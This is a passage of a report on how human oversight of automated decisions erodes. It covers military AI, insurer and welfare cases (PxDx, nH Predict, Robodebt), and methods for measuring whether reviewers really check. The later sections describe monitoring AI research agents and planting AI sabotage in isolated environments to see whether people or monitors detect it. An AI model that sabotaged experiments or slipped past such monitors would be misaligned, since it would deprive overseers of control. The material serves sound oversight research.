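In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested whether people who know something about AI are better at resisting its mistakes. They studied 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, then could change their answers after receiving advice from either an AI system or a human analyst.

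People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Automation bias was strongest among people who knew a little about AI, then levelled off among those who knew most. Task difficulty and people's self-confidence also affected whether they changed their answers.

If a little knowledge makes people more trusting, armed forces that plan to prepare officers with a short course might produce reviewers who defer to the AI more than complete beginners would. The experiment can't establish that, because it compared people with different backgrounds and didn't train anyone. The participants were also members of the public whose mistakes were harmless, whereas soldiers practise identification and know that an error may kill somebody.

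### Who sets the limits?

Armed forces buy much of their AI from private companies, and in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disputed whether a supplier may restrict how the military uses its AI. Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of its Claude models in lethal autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use them for "all lawful purposes". When Anthropic refused to drop its limits, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers.

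The courts have disagreed about this response. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). But The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that on 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) reports that 17 former officials supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". The ruling still stood in mid-November.

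NSPM-11 has meanwhile made the government's position general policy. It requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for lawful use. Freedberg (2026) connects the policy to the dispute in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*.

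There is a reasonable case for this policy, since a commander shouldn't have to rely on a system that its supplier can switch off during a battle, and voters can remove a government but not a software company. But the policy also removes a check from outside the chain of command. Nguyen and Horowitz point out that it is still unsettled whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress should decide which uses are acceptable. Even if Anthropic had kept its limits, they would have ruled out certain uses but not given officers more time to check a recommended target.

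International rules are unlikely to settle the question soon. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted countries to start negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons in 2026. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that a week-long conference in Geneva ended on 21 November with an agreement to work on a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to make it binding. Seven countries had proposed starting negotiations immediately. The conference decides by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. Activists accused Russia and the United States of preventing stronger language.

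Human control was among the disputed points. At an earlier session in March, several states sought a binding requirement for "context-appropriate human judgment and control" throughout a weapon's life, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that countries also lack a common definition of the weapons they are discussing. But a definition would not have satisfied states that want fewer restrictions. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that by February, China, Israel, Russia and the United States had refused to sign a joint declaration on military AI.

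### Would defense lose oversight early and show it late?

One argument for expecting armed forces to lose meaningful human oversight early is that delay is dangerous in combat. If one side approves each shot and the other lets its weapons fire automatically, the first may lose people while it waits. Missile defense already relies on automatic fire for this reason, and the US directive allows it through an exemption for defensive systems. Jamming is another reason to remove human approval, since an operator cannot approve an attack over a broken radio link. According to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia deployed a drone in February 2025, the V2U, that can choose and attack targets without a radio link to an operator.

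Armed forces are also preparing to use many more unmanned weapons. The Pentagon plans for a new Autonomous Warfare Command to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Unmanned weapons don't have to choose their own targets, but one person cannot pilot hundreds of drones at once.

Air-defense crews cannot get more time, but other kinds of operation involve less time pressure. An army planning to bomb a house tomorrow, for example, can spend an hour reviewing the file. If its officers spend only 20 seconds, that is largely because commanders have chosen to strike many targets quickly. The irreversibility of strikes doesn't explain an early loss of oversight either, since it gives commanders more reason to check.

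Armed forces also have safeguards that most employers lack. Soldiers work under rules of engagement and an identifiable chain of command, and may face prosecution for an unlawful attack. The US directive requires lawyers to review an autonomous weapon before development and again before use, and requires operators to be trained in what it can and cannot do. Horowitz thinks the governance of military AI should be based on human responsibility through the chain of command. Anduril's practice with the Altius suggests that such caution can keep people in the loop even when the technology could work without them.

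These safeguards work best on decisions that people make slowly and in advance. Lawyers can find a weapon lawful without examining each target an officer later approves with its help. Discipline ensures that soldiers follow a procedure, but it doesn't help if the procedure allows too little time. The Patriot crew was trained and followed its rules, but still shot down an allied aircraft. So the claim that meaningful oversight would be lost early is convincing for missile defense and plausible for long lists of targets that commanders want to strike quickly. It is much weaker for carefully planned strikes and for offensive weapons that still need an operator's approval.

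The claim that outsiders would learn of a loss of oversight late has better support. Armed forces have good reason to keep targeting records secret, since an enemy could use them to avoid attack. But the Pentagon has also declined to disclose which weapons go through its senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Arms inspectors cannot supply the missing information as they did with nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains that inspectors could distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one by measuring neutrons from its warheads. No comparable measurement exists for AI, including for whether an operator reads a file before approving it.

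How soon a failure becomes known depends partly on whom it kills. Britain knew at once that it had lost a Tornado, and its government had the standing and the motive to find out why. The public learnt of the alleged 20-second checks in Gaza about six months into the war, and only because officers talked to a journalist. Survivors of a strike can report who died, but they cannot know how long anyone spent checking the target.

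## What have lawsuits and inquiries shown about insurers and public agencies?

People can challenge the decisions that insurers and public agencies make about them. A patient whose insurer refuses to pay for a test gets a letter and can appeal or sue, as drivers did when Uber's software closed their accounts. A court can then order the insurer to hand over internal records. Survivors of an air strike are unlikely ever to see records of that kind. Lawsuits, leaks and a public inquiry have produced unusually detailed evidence about two American health insurers and the Australian government.

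Two of the three systems used simple rules, not machine learning. Cigna's software compared claims with a list, and Australia's Robodebt scheme divided a year's income by 26. They still matter here because a doctor who signs a refusal without opening the file isn't overseeing the decision, whether it came from a list or an advanced AI model. Simple rules should also be easier to oversee, since anyone who reads one can work out where it will go wrong.

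### A refusal every 1.2 seconds

In autumn 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay in a letter signed by one of its medical directors, saying the test was not medically necessary. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum obtained internal records showing that the director had refused about 60,000 claims in one month.

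Cigna had a list, called PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), of the tests and treatments it would accept for each illness. Software marked claims that didn't match the list, and former employees said doctors signed the refusals in batches without seeing patients' records. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

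Cigna called this description incorrect. It said PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct codes. It also said the reviews take place after treatment, so they never result in a denial of care. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

PxDx seems to have replaced automatic payment rather than careful review. Alan Muney, whose team created the list, said Cigna used to pay many small claims because reviewing them cost more than paying. In 2014 Cigna considered adding to the list a nerve test that it had been paying for without review. Its officials expected 17,800 more refusals a year and savings of $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. Former executives said processing a refusal in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars. On those figures, refusing these claims would save money only if doctors did not review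 them properly.

Muney argued that the list only identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse. If so, a doctor's review would add little, but the list could not account for van Terheyden's circumstances. A second Cigna doctor reviewed the case more closely but upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although van Terheyden's doctor had used the test to find the deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

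Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The judge later accepted that three of them lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Patients may find it hard to know whether PxDx was involved when they sue, because a refusal letter need not reveal how the insurer reached its decision. The case continues with other plaintiffs, and Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) filed in August. The court had scheduled a trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

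### UnitedHealth's predicted discharge dates

UnitedHealth's nH Predict estimates how long a patient leaving hospital will need to stay in a nursing home by comparing the patient with a database of six million earlier patients. Reporting by the health news site STAT, reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*, describes the case of Dolores Millam, who broke her leg in 2020. Her doctor ordered her to keep her weight off it for at least six weeks, but nH Predict estimated a stay of 15 days. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, stopped paying a couple of days after the predicted date, when Millam still could not go to the bathroom alone. She lost two appeals before a judge ruled that her care should be covered in full. Her stay of nearly three months had cost almost $40,000.

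The timing alone doesn't prove that the prediction decided the matter. A 2019 case involving another insurer that used nH Predict provides stronger evidence. A medical director at naviHealth, the company behind the software, cited the software's estimate of 16.6 days when asserting that an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder no longer qualified for care. According to its summary for the Online Journalism Awards, STAT later found that naviHealth aimed to keep stays within 1% of the predicted days overall and that employees risked dismissal if they did not follow the predictions closely. For a 15-day stay, 1% is less than four hours. Individual stays could vary more than that without the company missing an overall target, but employees under such pressure have a reason to distrust their own judgment.

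UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides who gets care. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that the company's roughly 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but not refuse it. According to the memorandum, only the company's doctors, about 122 people, can refuse care, and they judge each case without relying on nH Predict.

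According to the same filing, coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review a patient's stay, although they make the final decision. The software can therefore influence when someone considers whether to stop paying. A doctor might judge every file independently but receive some on day 15 instead of day 25.

Critics also point out that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for advance requests for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Medicare Advantage plans 'intentionally using prior authorization to boost profits'*. The figures come from a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from three insurers. UnitedHealthcare said the report mischaracterised its practices.

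The rise is weak evidence about nH Predict in particular, because UnitedHealthcare was automating other parts of the process too. The figures are also for requests made before a stay began, whereas most of the patients described in *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (Riebel, Asp, Morbey and colleagues, 2026) lost their coverage partway through a stay.

Those patients, or their families, are suing UnitedHealth in a case that began in November 2023. The court dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The main remaining question is whether UnitedHealth broke its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In March 2026 the court's *Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) required the company to hand over documents on whether it designed nH Predict to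 replace doctors' decisions, how it evaluated and disciplined coordinators, and what its internal AI Review Board did. The company does not have to hand over the source code or data. Under the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

### Robodebt

Of the three cases, only Robodebt has led to official findings. The scheme demanded repayment of supposed welfare overpayments. Software compared recipients' annual income in tax office records with the income they had declared each fortnight while on benefits. If the figures didn't match and the recipient didn't explain why, the scheme treated them as having earned the same amount in every fortnight of the year.

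Suppose a student spends half a year on benefits, earning nothing and truthfully declaring nothing, then works for the other half at A$1,000 a fortnight. The student earns A$13,000 for the year, an average of A$500 a fortnight. Robodebt would apply that average to the 13 fortnights on benefits and treat it as undeclared income, and the government would demand money back.

Before Robodebt, staff investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year and could ask employers for payslips. The scheme raised the number to about 20,000 a week and left people to find their own payslips, sometimes from years earlier.

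More human reviewers would not necessarily have prevented the false debts, because staff who processed cases by hand in the scheme's first year, which began in July 2015, also used averaging. The fault was in the rule, which officials could have changed. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the law. The scheme lacked what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions, rather than time or skill, since people with the authority to correct it kept it running.

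Individual appeals exposed the fault but did not stop it. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the government neither challenged the ruling nor changed the scheme. When Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, the government dropped her debt before the court could rule. That November, a few days after it stopped relying on averaging alone, the government conceded in a second case that Deanna Amato's debt was unlawful. In 2020 it promised to refund A$721 million.

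### When does a signature make a decision human?

In Europe, the answer depends on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to.

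The World Economic Forum essay on the oversight paradox explains that regulators don't accept a token review, so a company can't avoid the rule just by having an employee sign each decision. The reviewer must have the authority to reverse the decision and enough knowledge to judge the information behind it.

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there could be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because the bank would not know how the score was calculated, and SCHUFA, which would know, would not be responsible for the decision.

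On this reasoning, a signature does not make a decision human when the software's output largely determines what the person signs. If Cigna's former employees are right, a European insurer using a system like PxDx would find it hard to argue that its doctors made the decisions. An insurer whose doctors read each file before seeing a prediction would have a much better case. Many cases will be harder to judge, because the court did not say how strongly a person can rely on the output before the decision counts as automated. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. Such agreement is suspicious but not conclusive, since a careful bank would also usually agree with an accurate score.

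Several American states have passed laws aimed at insurers. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a licensed doctor or another competent health professional, not AI, to refuse care as medically unnecessary. An Arizona law that took effect in mid-2026 more directly addresses the problem alleged at Cigna, where doctors already signed every refusal. It requires a medical director to review each medical-necessity refusal individually, using independent medical judgment and not relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

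Neither state law sets a minimum review time, so an insurer could conduct very short reviews and still claim to comply unless a regulator inspected its records. Federal law also largely prevents states from regulating the private Medicare plans for which UnitedHealth used nH Predict, and many large employers' health plans are exempt from state insurance rules.

### Errors that nobody appeals

Private Medicare plans refused 3.2 million advance requests for care in 2023, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). Patients appealed only about 12% of these refusals, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. Patients therefore won roughly 307,000 appeals and left about 2.8 million refusals unchallenged.

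Probably fewer than 80% of those untested refusals were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Some appeals also succeed because a doctor sends a missing document, so the original refusal may have been reasonable. But if even one in five untested refusals was wrong, that would add about 563,000 errors, far more than the appeals revealed.

The widely quoted claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate has the same weakness. The lawsuit alleges that about 90% of appealed refusals were overturned, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 100,000 refusals would lead to about 200 appeals, of which about 180 would succeed. The 90% figure doesn't measure how many of the other 99,800 refusals were wrong.

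Low appeal rates can also make poor review profitable. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx refusal, and a former executive told ProPublica that refusing everything and waiting for appeals "makes sense" from a cost perspective. A successful appeal can recover a charge like van Terheyden's $350, but it may come too late to help a patient who has already missed weeks of rehabilitation. A manager at a New York hospice told STAT that patients expected to die within three months could face appeals lasting up to two and a half years.

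### How late is the warning?

| System | In use from | First major press reports | Delay | First court ruling on the practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna's PxDx | Between 2010 and early 2013 | March 2023 | 10 to 13 years | None yet; at least 14 years by the 2027 trial date |
| UnitedHealth's nH Predict | July 2019 | March 2023 | 3 years 8 months | None yet; 8 years 5 months by the date for trial readiness |
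| Robodebt | July 2015 | December 2016 | 1 year 5 months | November 2019, after 4 years 4 months |

The press exposed all three practices before any court ruled on them. Robodebt probably became public soonest because it demanded money from huge numbers of people, who could compare their letters, whereas someone with a $350 medical bill may just pay it. Patients sued Cigna four months after ProPublica's report, and UnitedHealth eight months after STAT's first article.

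Lawsuits are therefore more useful for proving a loss of oversight than for detecting one early. They can force a company to produce records that journalists cannot demand, but many of these may stay confidential, and a settlement can end a case before a court decides what happened. The royal commission could question officials in public and publish its findings, but it reported eight years after Robodebt began.

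By the time a lawsuit produces proof, the system may have changed. UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using nH Predict for advance requests in May 2023, so a trial in late 2027 would partly concern a practice that ended more than four years earlier. If an insurer introduced a new AI reviewer today and events moved at the same pace, the first major press reports would appear in 2030 and a lawsuit would be ready for trial in 2035.

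## How can a loss of oversight be measured?

An insurer or public agency could test its reviewers and learn within weeks whether they are checking anything. If it waits for a lawsuit, finding out may take a decade. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that organisations stop treating a reviewer's presence as evidence of oversight and test whether reviewers can change outcomes.

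### Why approval rates are not enough

Suppose an AI agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are bad, and two people each review all of them.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad actions stopped, out of 100 | 80 | 10 |
| Good actions wrongly rejected, out of 9,900 | 198 | 277 |
| Total rejected | 278 | 287 |
| Approval rate | 97.2% | 97.1% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 10% |

Reviewer B overrides the agent slightly more often than A, so a manager who took overrides as a sign of diligence would prefer B, who misses 90 of the 100 bad actions. The approval rate depends almost entirely on how reviewers treat good actions, because good actions far outnumber bad ones. Catching all 100 bad actions instead of none would lower the approval rate by only one percentage point.

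A catch rate can mislead too, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every bad action. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) therefore recommends recording false alarms and combining the two rates into a single score:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is zero. Someone who rejects actions at random scores zero. Reviewer A, whose false-alarm rate is 2%, scores 2.90, and Reviewer B, whose rate is 2.8%, scores 0.63.

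Override rates are more useful if somebody checks the overrides. A second person who examined the rejected actions would find that A was right to reject about 29% of them and B about 3%. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, tells organisations to log each override and the reasons for it. But the log doesn't include the bad actions that reviewers approved. To find those, an organisation would have to recheck a random sample of approvals. In 1,000 approvals from each, it would expect to find about two bad actions for A and nine for B.

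*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests comparing the operator's override rate with the machine's measured error rate, because an operator who never overrides a machine known to make mistakes is not reviewing its output. This test exposes the worst cases, but B would pass it easily.

Software companies and customer service departments can supply approval rates from their existing logs, as can insurers and public agencies where a person signs each decision. Planners' changes to inventory orders are equally easy to count. People at trading firms don't approve individual trades, so these firms have no approval rates to supply, and armed forces usually keep theirs secret.

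### Review times and written comments

Time per decision is better evidence that a review didn't happen than that one did. Nobody can read a patient's file in the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors reportedly averaged, but a reviewer may also keep a file open for ten minutes without reading it. Averages also hide how reviewers divide their time. A clerk who spends two seconds on each of nine files and ten minutes on the tenth averages about a minute per file, and that split could reflect either sensible priorities or neglect.

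*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes comparing the time available for review with the time a competent reviewer needs. If a competent reviewer could not finish before the action takes effect, the organisation should take that action out of the approval queue and supervise it by setting limits instead. Insurers, agencies and customer service departments could supply review times from their case-management software. Software engineers' tools more often record how long a pull request waited than how long anyone spent reading it.

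The share of software reviews with a written comment is easy to calculate, and there is some evidence that it matters. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2014 study by McIntosh and others in which participation in code review predicted how many defects appeared after release. But that study predates coding agents, and a reviewer can now have an AI system write the comment.

Other sectors could measure this in a similar way if reviewers recorded their own judgment before seeing the AI's. An insurer could then count how often its doctors disagreed with the software and how often they changed their judgment to match it. This would still miss cases where both were wrong.

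### A precedent from airports

To calculate a catch rate, someone has to know which decisions are bad. Organisations can know this by planting errors themselves, as airports do. In threat image projection, airport X-ray machines add stored images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of some passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image. The UK's Department for Transport approves a standard library of these images for British equipment.

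*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) covers about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years, and nearly 1,200 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more planted images were also more likely to find the real items, so the planted images measure a relevant ability.

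The scores overstated how well screeners performed, though. Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests and a higher share of the planted images. One likely reason is that some planted images look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images. The ratings suggest that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Planted errors are therefore better for comparing reviewers with each other or over time than for estimating how many real errors they miss.

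### How to run a planted-error test

Suppose the online shop wants to know how many wrong refusals its reviewers catch. It must first choose which kind of error to test, because reviewers who notice wrong delivery dates may still overlook misread photographs. An expert then takes past refusals, confirms that they were correct, and changes the delivery date in some of them. The shop mixes the changed and unchanged cases into the normal queue and uses the unchanged ones to measure false alarms.

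The number of planted errors determines how precise the result is. If reviewers catch a share p of n errors, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If reviewers catch 80 out of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 72% to 88%. Halving its width would take four times as many planted errors. A good chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70% between one quarter and the next would require about 290 in each quarter. Even reviewers who catch all of 30 planted errors might still miss up to a tenth of such errors in the long run.

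The formula assumes that each result is independent, so the shop should spread the errors over many reviewers and shifts. It also covers only chance variation, so its interval of about 12% to 16% for the 13.6% catch rate in Anthropic's test doesn't allow for differences between paid testers and working engineers.

A hundred planted errors a month would make up about 0.1% of the shop's 86,400 decisions. Scoring reviewers individually takes many more planted errors. Buser and colleagues found that each screener had to see about 100 planted images before 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflected real differences rather than chance. Reaching 80%, the minimum they recommend for scores that affect someone's job, took 214 images on average. More images were needed as screeners improved, because scores close to 100% don't separate good screeners from very good ones. Replacing the easiest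 images helps with this.

Reviewers, like airport screeners, may know that their organization plants errors, but they must not be able to tell which cases are planted. Their supervisors shouldn't be able to tell either, because they might warn reviewers or assign the cases to their best staff. The planted cases have to arrive at ordinary times and look like real ones.

Planting errors frequently changes the behavior it is meant to measure. The airport studied by Buser and colleagues planted threats in 2.9% of bags. If the shop planted bad decisions at that rate when only one real decision in 1,000 was bad, its reviewers would see about 30 times as many errors as they would without planting, and would probably pay more attention. This helps if the planting continues, but a short test at that rate would overstate how well people normally review.

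The shop also has to decide what counts as catching an error. *EduPanel* (2026) describes experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings, and noticed large errors more often than small ones, but they rarely changed their own ratings. A clerk who suspects that a refusal is wrong but lets it through hasn't helped the customer, so the catch rate should count only the wrong refusals that the clerk stops.

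No planted error should be able to hurt anyone, even if every reviewer approves it. Each sector would need its own safe substitute:

| Sector | Possible planted error | How to keep it harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | A security hole in a pull request | Block the merge automatically |
| AI companies' research | Mislabelled data in an experiment | Use a copy and keep the results out of real training |
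| Trading | A program that keeps sending orders | Connect it to a simulated exchange |
| Customer service | A refusal based on a wrong delivery date | Invent the customer |
| Logistics | An order for 500 machines instead of 50 | Hold it back from the supplier |
| Defense | A friendly aircraft labelled as a missile | Use a simulator |
| Insurance and public administration | A refusal that contradicts the file | Invent the patient or claimant |

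In trading, the test should show whether automatic limits stop the program and how long staff take to disconnect it. Such a test would probably have revealed that Knight Capital had not connected its $2 million limit to its orders. In military defense, simulators have a weakness, because a crew that knows no missile is coming can wait without fear.

Planting errors also means deceiving staff. This is fairer if managers tell staff in advance that tests happen and don't punish anyone on the basis of a few cases. In a test with ten planted errors, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors in the long run has about a one-in-eight chance of catching six or fewer. If the whole team scores badly, managers should look first at the workload they have set.

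### How long errors last

The time between a bad decision and its correction measures oversight across the whole system, including errors that individual reviewers miss. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) divides this time into three parts: from an agent's action to an AI monitor's warning, from the warning to a person's review, and from the review to a fix. Measuring each part separately helps show where the delay is. If the warning comes within a minute but nobody reads it for three days, a faster monitor won't help.

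The average time to discover real errors looks shorter than it should, because it leaves out errors that nobody has found yet. Suppose ten refusals are wrong, and the shop discovers five within a day and the other five after two years. At the end of the first month, its average time to discovery is under a day. The shop could correct for this by rechecking a random sample of old decisions and reporting how many errors it had missed.

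Trading firms can supply the most precise figures, since their systems record the time of every order. Software companies can measure the time from merging a fault to repairing it, if they can trace the fault to a particular change. Insurers know when an appeal overturned a refusal, but most patients never appeal. In defense, an investigation may establish when an error occurred, but nobody can reverse a strike.

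### Practice runs without the AI

A team can have a high catch rate because its software finds nearly every error. If an AI checker flags 90 of 100 planted errors and people catch two of the remaining ten, the combined rate is 92%, although people caught only a fifth of what the checker missed. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes measuring the share of flaws that get past both the software and the people. That is the right figure for estimating how much harm gets through, but it doesn't show what would happen if the checker failed.

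*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* proposes testing people with the automated checker switched off. In its calculated example, a hypothetical organisation detects 91.1% of errors with the checker and 50.0% without it, with a 5% false-alarm rate in both cases. A good combined score can therefore conceal much weaker human performance. To detect 90% without the checker, the organisation would need about 3.4 times as much human capability, because in the paper's model the ability to distinguish errors from correct work (d′) rises only roughly with the square root of capability.

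People know when they are in a practice run and may try harder than usual, so the result shows how well they can do. Planting hidden errors in their ordinary work shows how well they normally do, and comparing the two results helps explain a failure. If reviewers catch 80% of errors in a practice run but 10% in ordinary work, they probably lack time or attention. If they catch 10% in both, they probably lack skill or information.

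Insurers, public agencies and customer service departments could cheaply test whether staff can still work without AI by giving them old cases, and software companies could do the same with old code. Warehouse planners could forecast a week's orders by hand. Traders can't send orders by hand as fast as a computer, but they can practise shutting down a trading program.

### Can the people responsible explain the work?

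A researcher might find a planted bug without understanding the experiment around it. Bodkin and colleagues therefore propose comprehension audits, in which independent experts question the people responsible for a piece of AI research. The auditors choose a contribution, such as a completed experiment or a change to how a company trains its models, and study its code and records. They then call the main contributors to a meeting at short notice.

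The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes. Contributors may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. They must thoroughly understand the design, what the code does, and why they made their main decisions, and be familiar with the findings and how they analysed them. They don't have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, since researchers in the field often don't know. No one person has to understand everything, as long as each important aspect can be explained by at least one contributor.

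| Grade | What the auditors found | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Acceptable understanding of everything they examined | Optional recommendations |
| Conditional pass | A gap in a less important area, or one that a departing colleague left | A deadline for filling it |
| Failure | A serious gap in an important area | The company pauses releases that depend on the work |

If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the company must also pause such releases until it does. After repeated failures, a team can lose its permission to release anything.

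If a share f of contributions would fail an audit, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding one. At 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. A few audits are therefore good at detecting widespread ignorance but poor at ruling it out, because 17 passes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 16%.

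Bodkin and colleagues answer several objections. Contributors could study just before the meeting, so auditors give little notice and look for evidence that contributors already understood the work when the team approved it. Contributors could also become scapegoats, so the grade applies to the work, and the company is not allowed to discipline contributors because of the grade. Bodkin and colleagues also reply that nobody has shown AI review to be good enough to make human understanding unnecessary.

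The auditors' independence is harder to secure. There are few leading AI companies, and outside evaluators mostly depend on those companies' voluntary cooperation, so an auditor who gives a major project a failing grade may not be invited back. The strongest remedy Bodkin and colleagues propose is a law requiring audits by someone the company didn't choose.

Nobody has yet tried the method. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take auditors about 1,000 hours and company staff about 150. They concede that a pilot that found no gaps could reflect either excellent understanding or a weak test. To check, auditors could also question people who had read only a summary of the work, without being told which group each person belonged to.

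Such audits could also work in software engineering and in other sectors where a team is responsible for an AI system. Auditors could ask an insurer's managers to explain how their software selects claims to refuse. But people who understand a flaw may still not correct it. An audit would probably not have stopped Robodebt, since government lawyers had warned about the flaw before the scheme began.

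### Measures for automated AI research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al.) proposes 14 measures for AI companies. The measures aim to track the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight research needs and how much it gets. Tracking the gap is useful because it can widen even if people review as much as before, for example if agents run more experiments or start making riskier decisions.

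Researchers can use the planted-error method to test a company's whole system of oversight. They instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments in an isolated copy of the company's research environment and count how often a person or monitor detects the sabotage. This shows whether the company could catch sabotage, but not how likely its models are to attempt it.

For another measure, the company samples AI-produced code and analyses and records how each was reviewed, what defects it had and when someone found them. If closely reviewed work had as many defects as unreviewed work, the reviews might be achieving little, or people may be choosing the hardest work for close review. Chan and colleagues think this measure would take more effort than their other oversight measures.

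Their easier suggestions are to track how researchers spend their time, list what AI systems may do without approval, and ask staff what part AI played in each high-stakes decision, such as launching a large training run. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* similarly examines permissions, scoring the code that runs an agent for potential impact and for oversight. Lists and code show where a person could intervene, but not whether anyone does.

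Bodkin and colleagues object that none of these measures has a defined level at which a company should stop. Chan and colleagues instead rely on combinations of measures. For example, if AI plays a growing part in high-stakes decisions while defects in its work increase, there is good reason to investigate even without an agreed limit.

### Indicators for a whole economy

Measures of single organisations can't show whether people are losing influence over society as a whole. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) suggests economic, cultural and political indicators of that loss, but only a few of them correspond to regularly collected statistics.

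| Indicator | Does anyone collect it now? |
|---|---|
| Labour's share of GDP | Yes, national statistical agencies do |
| AI's share of GDP, separate from labour and capital | No, national accounts have no such category |
| Share of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes | No |
| Spending by AI systems without supervision | No |
| Share of popular content that AI creates | In part, for some platforms |
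| How common and how deep people's relationships with AI are | In part, through surveys |
| Complexity of legislation | Not routinely, but researchers can calculate it from published laws |
| AI's role in courts, policymaking and security agencies | In part, where governments list the AI tools they use |

Kulveit and colleagues also want to know how changes in one area affect another, such as whether AI companies' growing wealth gives them more influence over the laws that govern them. They suggest tracking the use of AI in lobbying and looking for early signs of such feedback loops. They leave open the point at which a loss of human influence would become critical.

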